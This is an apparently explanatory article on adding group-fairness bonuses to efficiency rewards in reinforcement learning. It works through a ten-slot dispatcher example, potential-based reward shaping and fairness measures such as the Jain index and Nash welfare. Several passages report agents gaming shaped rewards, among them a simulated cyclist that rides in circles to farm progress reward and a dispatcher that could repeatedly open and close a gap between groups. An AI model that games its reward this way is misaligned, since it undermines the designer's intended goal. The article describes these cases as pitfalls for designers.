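# Adding a group-fairness bonus to an efficiency reward: how it changes what a learned policy optimises

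## The efficiency objective, the fairness bonus and a small example

A group-fairness bonus is an extra reward that a designer adds when training a program to allocate something scarce, such as hospital care, parcel deliveries, taxi rides or loans. The training method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes decisions, receives a numerical reward, and learns over many attempts to favour the decisions that earn more. Designers usually tie the reward to output, such as patients treated, parcels delivered or fares earned. A program that learns from output alone may serve some groups of people well and others hardly at all. To counter this, the designer adds the bonus at the end of each run of decisions, and its size depends on how the groups fared.

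Adding the fairness bonus changes the goal of training from finding the policy with the largest output to finding the one with the largest sum of output and bonus. These two policies may behave quite differently.

### Decisions, rewards and returns

Suppose a dispatcher assigns ten service slots in a day, one after another, to two equally sized groups of people, A and B. Each slot yields 3 units of benefit if it goes to A and 2 if it goes to B, perhaps because B lives further from the depot and a van reaches fewer people there in an hour. The dispatcher may also leave a slot empty, which yields nothing.

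The *state* is the situation at the moment of a decision. For the dispatcher, it includes the number of slots left and, if the designer supplies them, the *running totals*, meaning what each group has received so far. The *action* is the choice made: A, B or empty. The *reward* is the number that results, here 3, 2 or 0. An *episode* is one pass through the ten slots, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state; in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. An average is needed because most real problems involve chance, such as who will ask for a delivery later in the day.

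Many systems also apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. The designer picks a discount factor below 1 and multiplies each reward by it once for every step of delay. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (Raman, Shah and Dickerson, 2021) uses a factor of 0.9 and matches riders to drivers once a minute, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. The dispatcher's ten slots need no discounting, so the order in which the groups receive them doesn't affect the return.

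The same vocabulary applies to much larger problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, by Li, Mao and colleagues, treats ventilator rationing as a daily decision. The state lists each intensive-care patient's medical condition and whether they are on a ventilator. An action decides for all beds at once who gets a ventilator, within the hospital's stock. The reward is +1 for each patient who leaves alive after ventilation and −1 for each who dies, minus a small penalty for ventilator use. In the main setting, the hospital may not take a ventilator away from a patient who still needs it, so each day's choices limit later ones. That dependence is the reason to use reinforcement learning here instead of a formula that ranks the patients afresh each morning.

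### Groups and what they receive

A *group* is any set of people the designer wants to compare with others. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, define groups by one or more characteristics, such as gender or nationality, and allow groups to overlap. They also let membership change over time. For example, a job applicant may be older when they reapply, and a bank customer may make a payment from another continent while travelling. Sometimes the data don't include the characteristic of interest. Raman and colleagues had no record of riders' race or other protected attributes, so they used neighbourhoods, drawn by clustering locations on latitude and longitude.

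The *group outcome* is the total benefit that a group receives in an episode. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) collect these totals in a payoff vector, which has one number for each agent or group, and compute both efficiency and fairness from it. Delivery and ridesharing studies tend to use the share of a group's requests that the system serves instead, and some work uses the average benefit per member. The choice matters when groups differ in size. If group B had twice as many members as group A, equal totals would give members of B half as much on average. The dispatcher's groups are the same size, so totals and averages give the same comparison.

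### Why efficiency alone can starve a group

Write u_A and u_B for the two group outcomes and π for the policy. The *unshaped objective*, the goal before anyone adds a fairness term, is

E(π) = the average over episodes of (u_A + u_B).

This sum gives each unit of benefit the same weight, whichever group receives it. The best policy therefore gives each slot to the group that benefits most from it, which is group A at all ten decisions. The resulting outcomes are (30, 0). We call this the *efficient policy*.

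The size of A's advantage doesn't affect the result. Even if a slot for B yielded 2.99 units, the efficient policy would give B nothing. B gets slots only if A runs out of people to serve or if each further slot benefits A less than the one before. If A could use only seven slots, for example, B would receive the remaining three. Many real problems have such limits, and in those the efficient policy underserves the group that benefits less per slot but still gives it some service.

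Geography often causes the difference in yield. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2020) write in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service* that policies that maximise the number of customers served favour those who take the fewest resources to serve, typically people who live near the depot or near other customers. They add that in earlier routing studies, policies favoured lucrative central areas over rural ones, and that this was especially true of the high-quality policies. A better optimiser therefore won't remove the disparity and may well increase it. Their motivating case is Amazon, which was accused in 2016 of leaving certain minority neighbourhoods out of its same-day service. The company gave two reasons based on efficiency rather than race: those areas had few Prime members and lay far from its warehouse.

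Ridesharing may add a feedback loop. In *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023) suggest, without measuring the effect, that an algorithm which maximises the share of requests served could concentrate cars downtown and reduce service in the suburbs. People there would then request fewer rides, which would make the suburbs seem even less worth serving. A similar problem occurs at road junctions, where signals that maximise throughput keep a main road moving while the side streets wait. For this reason, Singh, Subitha and Kavitha (2026), in *Beyond static snapshots*, add a term to their signal controller's reward that balances the queues on all approaches.

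### Adding the bonus

A *fairness bonus* is a reward that arrives once, at the end of the episode, and depends on the group outcomes. Let F(π) be its average over episodes. The *shaped objective* is then

E(π) + λF(π),

where the *weight* λ (lambda) sets how much one unit of the fairness measure counts against one unit of efficiency. With λ = 0 the unshaped objective returns.

The simplest bonus is the *worst-off bonus*, which equals the outcome of the group that received least. Other measures penalise the gap or the spread between groups. Under the efficient policy, group B receives nothing, so the bonus is zero. The *equal policy* gives A four slots at 3 units each and B six slots at 2 units each, so the outcomes are (12, 12) and the total is 24. This policy equalises outcomes rather than slots. Giving each group five slots would leave A with 15 and B with 10.

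| Policy | Slots (A, B) | Outcomes (A, B) | Total | Total plus worst-off bonus, λ = 0.25 | Total plus worst-off bonus, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 10, 0 | 30, 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal | 4, 6 | 12, 12 | 24 | 27 | 36 |

At λ = 0.25 the efficient policy still scores higher than the equal policy. At λ = 1 the equal policy scores 36, the highest score possible with ten slots. While B is the worst-off group, its benefit counts twice in the shaped objective, once in the total and once in the bonus, where it is weighted by λ. A slot for B is therefore worth 2 + 2λ units, compared with 3 for a slot for A. This is 2.5 units at λ = 0.25, too few to change the decision, and 4 units at λ = 1.

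Some researchers write the trade-off as a weighted average. Chen and colleagues maximise (1 − α) times the overall service rate plus α times the lowest regional rate, and Kumar and Yeoh use the same form with β in place of α. Dividing by 1 − α gives the shaped objective with λ = α/(1 − α), so the two rank policies identically. An α of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and an α of 0.8 to λ = 4. At α = 1 the efficiency term vanishes, which no finite λ can reproduce.

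Efficiency is worth keeping in the sum because a measure based only on the difference between the groups gives every equal outcome the same score, however low the outcomes are. Counting only how many slots each group gets, the dispatcher can fill the ten slots or leave them empty in 66 ways. Three of these produce equal outcomes, (12, 12), (6, 6) and (0, 0), which all get the same score. Chen and colleagues note that a delivery company could achieve perfect equality by serving nobody. Raman and colleagues keep driver income in their objective to prevent the success rates from all falling to zero.

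Choosing λ is difficult. Cimpean and colleagues observe that much earlier work on fair reinforcement learning fixes the balance between performance and fairness through the reward, although the people with a stake in the outcome can rarely say in advance what balance they want. In the dispatcher's case, λ = 0.25 and λ = 1 both seem moderate, but B gets nothing under one of them.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), which opened the study of the subject, defines fairness differently. It requires that an algorithm never favour one action over another that has a higher long-term reward. In its main example, a firm may not target one population of applicants over another unless hiring from it brings more long-run benefit. The efficient policy meets this requirement, since a slot for A always brings more than a slot for B. The equal policy violates it six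 times. A group-fairness bonus addresses the complaint that B ended the day with nothing, which this merit-based definition does not remedy.

### Deliveries, hospitals and rides

Same-day delivery is the closest real counterpart to the ten slots. Chen and colleagues divide a service area into regions. Each time a customer places an order, their dispatcher decides whether to accept it and which vehicle to assign, without knowing what orders will follow. The state includes the number of requests received and accepted so far in each region, so the policy has a version of the running totals. Their fairness term is a worst-off bonus on regional service rates, but they add it to the reward order by order rather than all at once at the end of the day.

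*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital in which three programs work together. One sends arriving patients to wards, one assigns nurses and robots to escort those who need help moving, and one shifts doctors to wherever queues build up. Patients with impaired mobility are the group at risk because they move slowly and may have to wait for an escort. The fairness term is a penalty on the difference in average return between groups, again with a weight λ. It is part of the formula that the training algorithm optimises, not the reward from the environment. In the ventilator problem, Li and colleagues instead put the penalty in the reward. Their penalty grows as the ethnic mix of ventilated patients departs from that of arriving patients. To compute it, they add eight running counts to the state, two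 for each of four ethnic groups.

In ridesharing, Raman and colleagues maximise total driver income minus λ times the variance across neighbourhoods in the share of requests served. Kumar and colleagues group passengers more finely, by the pair of areas where a trip starts and ends. They leave the learned part of the system unchanged and adjust the score of each possible match at dispatch, raising it for passengers from groups that have been served poorly and lowering it for those from groups that have been served well.

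These systems differ in what they measure, when they reward it and how heavily they weight it, and a designer can get any of the three wrong. Before trusting a fairness bonus, one would want to know whether it rewards a better outcome for group B or only a smaller gap between B and A. One would also want to know how much it reduces efficiency. The dispatcher loses 6 of 30 units if the equal policy replaces the efficient one. Since a trained policy will tend to score well on whatever its designer rewarded, one would need evidence other than the score to know whether the bonus worked.

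## Why a bonus paid at the end of an episode changes the best policy

Designers often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, a practice called *reward shaping*. Many tasks give no reward until the end of a long series of steps, which a program that starts by acting at random may rarely reach. Small rewards for signs of progress give it something to learn from before then. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual view of the extra reward as a learning aid: the program trains on the original reward plus the extra one, but researchers judge it by the original alone.

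In a formula, a fairness bonus looks like any other term added to the reward, but the designer who adds it wants the finished policy to serve group B, even if output falls. Whether an extra reward changes the policy's aim in this way depends on its value at the end of the episode, and a theorem from 1999 gives the exact condition.

### Extra rewards that cancel

Badly chosen extra rewards can teach a program the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Bahrpeyma recounts, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without ever reaching the goal. This happens when a program gains reward for approaching a place but loses none for moving away.

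Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be a rough guess at how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a payment, and moving back incurs a charge. According to the theorem, this extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

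The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through the states s_0, s_1, and so on up to s_T. Discounting multiplies the extra reward at step t by γ^t, so the extras add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s_1), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s_1). These cancel. The same happens to the potential of every other state between the first and the last, so the sum *telescopes* to

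γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The policy has no influence on Φ(s_0), because the starting state is set before the policy makes any decision. Subtracting Φ(s_0) therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. The term γ^T Φ(s_T) can change the ranking, because it depends on the final state, which the policy helps determine.

This final term does not change the best policy in the settings of the original 1999 proof. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that the proof covers only tasks that go on forever and tasks with a single absorbing state, meaning one the process never leaves. In an endless task with γ below 1, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the term disappears. With a single absorbing state, the policy's choices cannot affect the term. Most practical training instead uses finite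 episodes that can end in many different states.

### The potential of the final state

A small counterexample in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how a bonus paid at the end of an episode can change the best policy. A program chooses between two actions, each of which ends the episode. The first earns 0 and leads to a state with potential 1,000. The second earns 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. The second action is better under the original reward. If the starting state has potential zero, the bonus adds the final state's potential multiplied by the discount factor γ, so the first action is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The first action then has the higher value whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and discount factors in practice are nearly always far higher.

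Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, so that the final term vanishes and the theorem holds again. The condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, because the state at the cut-off is the last one in the sum. The dispatcher's day is such an episode, since it stops after ten slots. It can end in 66 different states, one for each way of filling or skipping those slots.

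Grześ shows that when γ = 1, the designer can safely give all final states any shared potential, not just zero, because every policy then receives the same constant whatever it did. A fairness bonus that met this condition would be the same for (30, 0) and (12, 12).

Final potentials can do more damage when several programs learn together, as in the simulated hospital of La Malfa and colleagues. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only its own strategy. Grześ takes a two-player game with endings worth 10, 9 and −10, in which no equilibrium leads to the −10 ending. If the designer attaches a large enough potential to that ending and stops the game there, a new equilibrium appears in which both players head for it.

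### The fairness bonus as a final potential

For the dispatcher, write x_A and x_B for the running totals, and let the potential of a state be

Φ = λ · min(x_A, x_B).

At the start of the day, both running totals are zero, so the potential is also zero. At the end, the totals equal the group outcomes, so the final potential is λ times the outcome of the worst-off group. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over the day add up to the final potential, which is the weighted worst-off bonus.

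The same construction works for any other episode-end bonus. Every earlier state has a potential of zero, and the final state has a potential equal to the weighted bonus divided by γ. All the extra rewards are then zero except the last, which equals the weighted bonus. A fairness bonus given at the end of an episode is therefore a non-zero final potential, which Grześ's condition rules out.

The table compares the two policies at λ = 0.6.

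| Policy | Outcomes (A, B) | Output alone | Final potential kept | Final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 30, 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal | 12, 12 | 24 | 24 + 7.2 = 31.2 | 24 |

With the final potential in place, the equal policy scores 1.2 units more than the efficient one, and no other way of using the ten slots scores higher. Setting the final potential to zero returns the scores to 24 and 30, and the best policy again serves only A. A designer can therefore train a second policy with the zeroed potential as a control. But a programmer who knows Grześ's condition and mistakes the fairness term for ordinary reward shaping might set the final potential to zero to correct it, which would remove the bonus without any error message.

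With a non-zero final potential, the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same, although it still can. For the dispatcher, the best policy changes when λ rises above 0.5. At λ = 0.5, a slot for B is worth 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 units, the same as a slot for A.

Grześ reaches the same conclusion by treating the choice of policy as a flow problem. Under each policy, a certain share of episodes ends in each final state. When γ = 1, the part of the extra reward that the policy can influence is the average potential of the final states, weighted by those shares. For the dispatcher, this average is λF(π), the fairness term in the shaped objective.

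An extra reward that does meet the condition has a much weaker effect. Many learning algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that will follow. The program starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them with experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. The extra reward is therefore equivalent to starting with better or worse estimates. A designer who wants group B to receive lasting service needs something that further experience won't undo.

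### Paying the bonus in instalments

Only the first and last potentials remain in the sum, so a designer can give the fairness bonus slot by slot without changing the shaped objective. The table shows one possible day under the equal policy at λ = 0.6. The last two columns list the extra reward with the final potential kept and with it set to zero.

| Slot | Goes to | Running totals (A, B) | Potential | Extra reward, final potential kept | Extra reward, final potential zero |
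|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 3, 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | A | 6, 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 6, 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | B | 6, 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | A | 9, 6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | B | 9, 8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | A | 12, 8 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | B | 12, 10 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | B | 12, 12 | 7.2 (or 0) | 1.2 | −6.0 |
| Sum | | | | 7.2 | 0 |

If the dispatcher served B six times and then A four times, A would be the group behind, so the instalments would come in A's slots instead, at 1.8 units each. They would again total 7.2 units. Instalments give the program earlier feedback, which may speed up learning, but they reward the same final outcomes as a single bonus at the end of the day.

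The designer has to keep the exact form of the extra reward. If γ is below 1, Grześ notes, plain differences Φ(s′) − Φ(s) don't cancel in general. Using them would also favour raising the lower total early in the day: with γ = 0.9, a plain difference of 1.2 counts for 1.08 at the second slot and about 0.46 at the tenth. Penalising drops in potential matters as much as rewarding rises. Suppose the potential falls as the gap between the groups grows, and the designer rewards every narrowing of the gap but doesn't penalise widening. The dispatcher could then collect extra reward by repeatedly opening and closing the gap, much as the bicycle rider did by circling.

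Setting only the last extra reward to zero, as Grześ once proposed, does not remove the bonus, because the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the sum. In the dispatcher's case, the bonus that the designer thought was gone would still reward raising the lower of the two totals over the first nine slots. The best plan would give B five of those slots and A four, then give the tenth to A. The totals after nine slots would be (12, 10), with 6 units of bonus collected in instalments. The final outcomes would be (15, 10), with a score of 25 + 6 = 31, against 30 for the efficient policy.

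### Why an invariant bonus cannot make the best policy fairer

Researchers call an extra reward *policy-invariant* if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the dispatcher's problem, every policy that maximises output ends with (30, 0). The optimal policies must therefore still end with (30, 0) after a policy-invariant reward is added, however much it rewards helping B along the way. This follows from the definition, so choosing a different potential can't change it.

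Ties are the one possible exception. Suppose a slot for B yielded 3 units, as a slot for A does. Every way of filling the ten slots would then produce 30 units, and a worst-off bonus of any positive weight would lead the dispatcher to choose (15, 15) over (30, 0) without reducing the total. Whether such a bonus counts as policy-invariant depends on the definition. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires that all the originally optimal actions remain tied and that every other action remain worse. Breaking a tie violates that standard, because (30, 0) would no longer be optimal. A looser standard, under which the new optimum need only be one of the old ones, would allow it. In the dispatcher's actual problem, a slot for B yields less than a slot for A, so there is no tie.

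Potential-based rewards also don't help when a trained network falls short of the best policy, as trained networks usually do. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that these rewards preserve the order of all policies by return, not only which one is best. The equal policy remains 6 units behind the efficient one, and a policy that gives B a single slot remains 1 unit behind.

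The theorem doesn't cover policies from incomplete training. An invariant reward for serving B could make the dispatcher serve B often for part of training, and a designer who stopped training then would have a fairer policy. But with more training or a better algorithm, the dispatcher would go back to serving only A.

### Methods that restore the original optimum

Several research groups have built methods that accept almost any extra reward and still recover the original best policy. These methods are useful when the extra reward is a hint that may be wrong. Applying them to a fairness bonus removes the effect the designer wanted.

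One approach is to phase out the extra influence. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which leaves the reward unchanged. The program learns one set of values from the original reward and another from the advice, and it chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero, after which only the original values determine the choice.

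Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a grid of four squares with deliberately bad advice, which rewarded the program for moving away from the goal. The program still learned the shortest route. With good advice, it learned faster than it did without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. The bad advice did least harm when it faded out over 5 episodes, while the good advice on the small grid worked best when it faded out over 50.

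Suppose the advice is the dispatcher's worst-off bonus at λ = 0.6, and call the fading weight ξ. A slot for B is worth 2 + 1.2ξ, which drops below 3 once ξ falls below 5/6, so the best policy would return to serving only A after a sixth of the fade. The designer could stop the fade earlier and hold ξ at, say, 0.9, but this would be a permanent fairness bonus with a weight of 0.54, and PIES would no longer guarantee the original optimum.

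The same paper corrects an earlier method, which built a potential from arbitrary advice during training. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the potential's current value biases each decision, rather than its starting value, and that the method could settle on a worse policy. Its inventors had claimed that the method was policy-invariant as long as the potential started at zero. The corrected version recovered the original optimum, but good advice slowed its learning.

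Another method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the extra rewards in full until the last step, then deducts their discounted total. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues designed it for *intrinsic motivation*, which means extra rewards for exploring, such as a reward for reaching an unfamiliar state. These rewards depend on what the program has already encountered, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. The telescoping sum still works because it requires only a number at each step, which need not be fixed by the current state.

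This can work very well as a learning aid. In one test, a program had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within a 640-step episode. Without an exploration bonus, it almost never succeeded at the two harder settings. At the setting where the bonus distorted the task most often, the program's behaviour with the ordinary bonus settled after about 6.1 million training steps, and it then needed 62 steps per episode on average. With a version of PBIM that also subtracts the average bonus from each one, its behaviour settled after about 1.3 million steps and it needed 51 per episode. Forbes and colleagues kept the faster learning and removed most of the detours that the bonus had encouraged.

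If the dispatcher's bonus came in instalments, PBIM would add them to the reward during the first nine slots and deduct them at the tenth, as in the last column of the table above. If the whole bonus came at the end of the day, the dispatcher would receive none of it, because PBIM replaces the last extra reward with a deduction for the earlier ones, and there would be no earlier ones.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea. Under its scheme, generalized reward matching, the designer may choose when to deduct each extra reward, provided that each is deducted exactly once and never before the program receives it. A bonus given at the end of an episode has no later step, so it must be deducted on the same step, which cancels it.

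These methods have trouble with long episodes even as learning aids. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried them on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do a great deal before scoring. With PBIM, the program never scored. The deduction at the end grows with the length of the episode because it must offset the discounting. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times the discounted total of the earlier bonuses. PIES did well at first, but its score fell as the exploration bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

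Forbes and colleagues' own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), estimates the original and extra returns separately and adjusts the extra reward only if that reward would change which actions are best by the original standard. A version that phases in the adjustment gradually scored higher than the unmodified exploration bonus. They also proved that some policy-invariant rewards can't take the form of a potential. Müller and Kudenko describe that form as necessary for invariance, but their statement concerns rewards that a designer writes without assumptions about the task, whereas ADOPS relies on estimates of the task's returns. This wider class of rewards wouldn't help group B, because ADOPS would cut the fairness bonus enough to keep it from making a slot for B more attractive than a slot for A.

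Some researchers deliberately keep a non-zero final potential. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) solve a simplified version of a task and use the result as a potential for the full version. In a task that rewards only reaching a goal, setting the final potential to zero would give every unsuccessful episode the same return, however close the program came. They therefore keep it, although it may change the optimal policy. To recover the original optimal policy, they train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the biased reward and decides what to try, while the other learns from the original reward and supplies the finished policy. If the bias were the worst-off bonus at λ = 0.6, the first learner would come to follow the equal policy, with four slots for A and six for B, and the second would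 learn from the same days to give A all ten. A designer who wants the fairer policy would have to deploy the first learner's policy.

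## What each measure of group fairness pays the policy to do

A fairness bonus that stays in the reward can change which policy is best, and how it does so depends on the measure used. The policy responds to what one more slot adds to its score, so a designer needs to know how much each measure adds when group B gets another unit, and how much it adds or subtracts when group A, which is already ahead, gets another.

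The efficient policy ends with outcomes of (30, 0). Moving one slot from A to B changes them to (27, 2) and lowers the total by 1. The table shows how this move changes seven measures, where "high" and "low" are the higher and lower group outcomes.

| Measure | Formula for two groups | At (30, 0) | At (27, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty | −(high − low) | −30 | −25 |
| Worst-off bonus | low | 0 | 2 |
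| Jain index | (high + low)² / [2(high² + low²)] | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gini coefficient (0 is equal) | (high − low) / [2(high + low)] | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Nash welfare, with 1 added | log(1 + high) + log(1 + low) | 3.43 | 4.43 |
| α-fair welfare, α = 0.5 | 2√high + 2√low | 10.95 | 13.22 |
| Generalised Gini welfare, weights ¾ and ¼ | ¾ low + ¼ high | 7.50 | 8.25 |

All seven measures improve, but on different scales, so a λ that suits one may be far too small for another. With two groups, the Jain index can rise only from 0.5 to 1, so a Jain bonus needs a λ of almost 11 to change the dispatcher's best policy, compared with 0.5 for the worst-off bonus.

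### The gap and the minimum

The gap penalty subtracts the difference between the group outcomes. Cimpean and colleagues base their whole framework on measures of this type, where zero means perfect fairness and any difference in treatment gives a negative number. One such measure, *statistical parity*, compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. Another, *equal opportunity*, makes the same comparison only among people for whom that decision would have been correct. An employer would find equal opportunity hard to compute because it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

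The gap narrows by 1 when B gains a unit or A loses one, so the gap penalty rewards both changes equally. It also penalises a gain to A even when B loses nothing. In the shaped objective, which also counts the total, a unit for A is worth 1 − λ and a unit for B is worth 1 + λ. If λ exceeds 1, A's gains reduce the score, so the policy can raise its score by levelling down, which means making A worse off without helping B.

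The worst-off bonus rises when B gains but doesn't change when A gains, so it is the same at (30, 10) as at (15, 10). With more than two groups, it depends only on the lowest group. If three groups have 2, 3 and 20 units, moving a unit from the third group to the second doesn't change the bonus.

A gap measured from the highest group to the lowest also does not depend on the groups in between. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) made this criticism of a related measure, the ratio of the lowest outcome to the highest, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*. Allocations of 1, 3 and 5 dollars and of 1, 4 and 5 dollars have the same ratio and the same gap.

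### The Jain index and the Gini coefficient

Jain, Chiu and Hawe worked at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and wanted a single number for how evenly a network shares its capacity. It had to work for any number of users, stay the same when the unit of measurement changed, lie between 0 and 1, and respond to every change in the allocation. Variance failed because converting dollars to cents multiplies it by 10,000. Their index for n groups is

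J = (u_1 + … + u_n)² / [n(u_1² + … + u_n²)].

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all groups receive the same amount and 1/n when one of the n groups receives everything. Engineers still use it to assess load balancing and congestion control, according to *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025).

Jain and colleagues proved that moving a small amount from a better-off user to a worse-off one always raises the index. They also found that giving one user more, while the other allocations stay the same, raises the index if that user's allocation is below a threshold and lowers it if above. The threshold is the sum of the squared allocations divided by the sum of the allocations. At (27, 2) it is 733/29, or about 25.3, so a further gain to A lowers the index. At (30, 0) it is exactly 30, and gains to A make no difference, so (60, 0) also scores 0.50.

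The *Gini coefficient*, familiar from statistics on income inequality, compares every pair of groups. In the form that Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings (2021) use in *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention*, it is

G = (the sum of |u_i − u_j| over all i and j) / (2n × total).

The Gini coefficient, G, is zero when all agents receive the same amount, so a designer would subtract it from the reward. In one example, three agents compete for three resources, and the allocation with the highest total gives two agents a value of 1 each and the third almost nothing, which makes G about one third. Subtracting G creates incentives similar to those of the Jain index. A transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one lowers G, and a gain to the better-off agent alone usually raises it.

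Both indices depend only on proportions, so (20, 10) and (2, 1) score the same, and neither index rewards a higher total in itself. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a small maze with three goals and recorded a separate return for each goal. The policy trained for the highest total had a combined return of 0.086 and a Jain index of 0.500. A policy that moved at random had a combined return of only 0.024 but an index of 0.710, because its returns were spread more evenly across the goals.

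### How an index can hide a starved group

Suppose nine groups receive 10 units each and a tenth group receives nothing. The Jain index is 90² / (10 × 900) = 0.90. Jain and colleagues proved that if k of n users share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n, so they take a score of 0.90 to mean that a scheme is unfair to 10% of its users.

Readers can rely on that interpretation only if they already know how the units are allocated. If five groups receive 10 units each and five receive 5 each, the index is also 0.90, even though every group receives something.

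| Ten groups | Total | Lowest outcome | Jain index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 10, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Five at 10, five at 5 | 75 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The allocation that starves the tenth group has a lower Gini coefficient, so it is the fairer of the two by that measure. It also has a higher total. If these were the only options, a policy trained on the total minus any positive multiple of the Gini coefficient would therefore starve the tenth group.

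The problem grows with the number of groups. Giving the starved group its first unit raises the Jain index by about 0.019 when there are ten groups, but by only about 0.002 with a hundred. A designer who divides a city into smaller neighbourhoods, perhaps to catch local neglect, weakens the incentive to serve any one of them. The worst-off bonus doesn't have this weakness. If only one group is at the bottom, its first unit raises the bonus by 1 however many groups there are.

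A designer can guard against this by reporting the lowest outcome next to the index. Jain and colleagues mention an older definition by Bharath-Kumar and Jaffe, which classes a scheme as unfair if any user gets nothing and as fair otherwise. They rejected it because it can't measure degrees of fairness, but it would have classed this scheme as unfair because the tenth group gets nothing.

### Nash and α-fair welfare

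*Nash welfare* is the product of the group outcomes. Researchers usually take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log u_1 + … + log u_n.

Under Nash welfare, a small gain to a group with outcome u is worth 1/u per unit. At (27, 2), a small gain to B therefore counts 13.5 times as much as the same gain to A. Unlike the gap penalty and the two indices, Nash welfare still rewards a gain to A, but only slightly.

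The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Nash welfare ranks every allocation that leaves a group with nothing below every allocation that gives each group something. This is awkward in training, where early policies may often leave a group with nothing. Adding 1 to each outcome before taking the logarithm keeps the score finite but makes it depend on the unit of measurement. The first slot for B raises the dispatcher's score by about 1.0. If the designer recorded benefit in hundredths of a unit, the same slot would raise it by about 5.2.

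If Nash welfare were the dispatcher's only objective, the best policy would give each group five slots, for outcomes of (15, 10). Their product is 150, compared with 144 for the equal policy. At that point, one more slot would raise either group's outcome by a fifth. Fixed weights would not guarantee the same result. If each unit for A had a weight of 1/15 and each unit for B a weight of 1/10, every slot would be worth 0.2, whoever received it, and (30, 0) would score as well as (15, 10). Kim and colleagues make the general point that fixed weights can allow several best policies with very different welfare. Nash welfare protects B because B's weight rises as its outcome falls.

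*α-fair welfare* lets the designer choose how steeply the weight rises. Its formula is

the sum of u^(1−α) / (1 − α) over all groups,

with the logarithm taking over at α = 1. A small gain to a group is worth 1/u^α per unit. As *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, explains, α = 0 gives the plain total, and the measure approaches the worst-off criterion as α grows towards infinity. If the dispatcher maximises this welfare alone, its best outcomes are (30, 0) at α = 0, (18, 8) at α = 0.5, (15, 10) at α = 1 and (12, 12) at α = 3.

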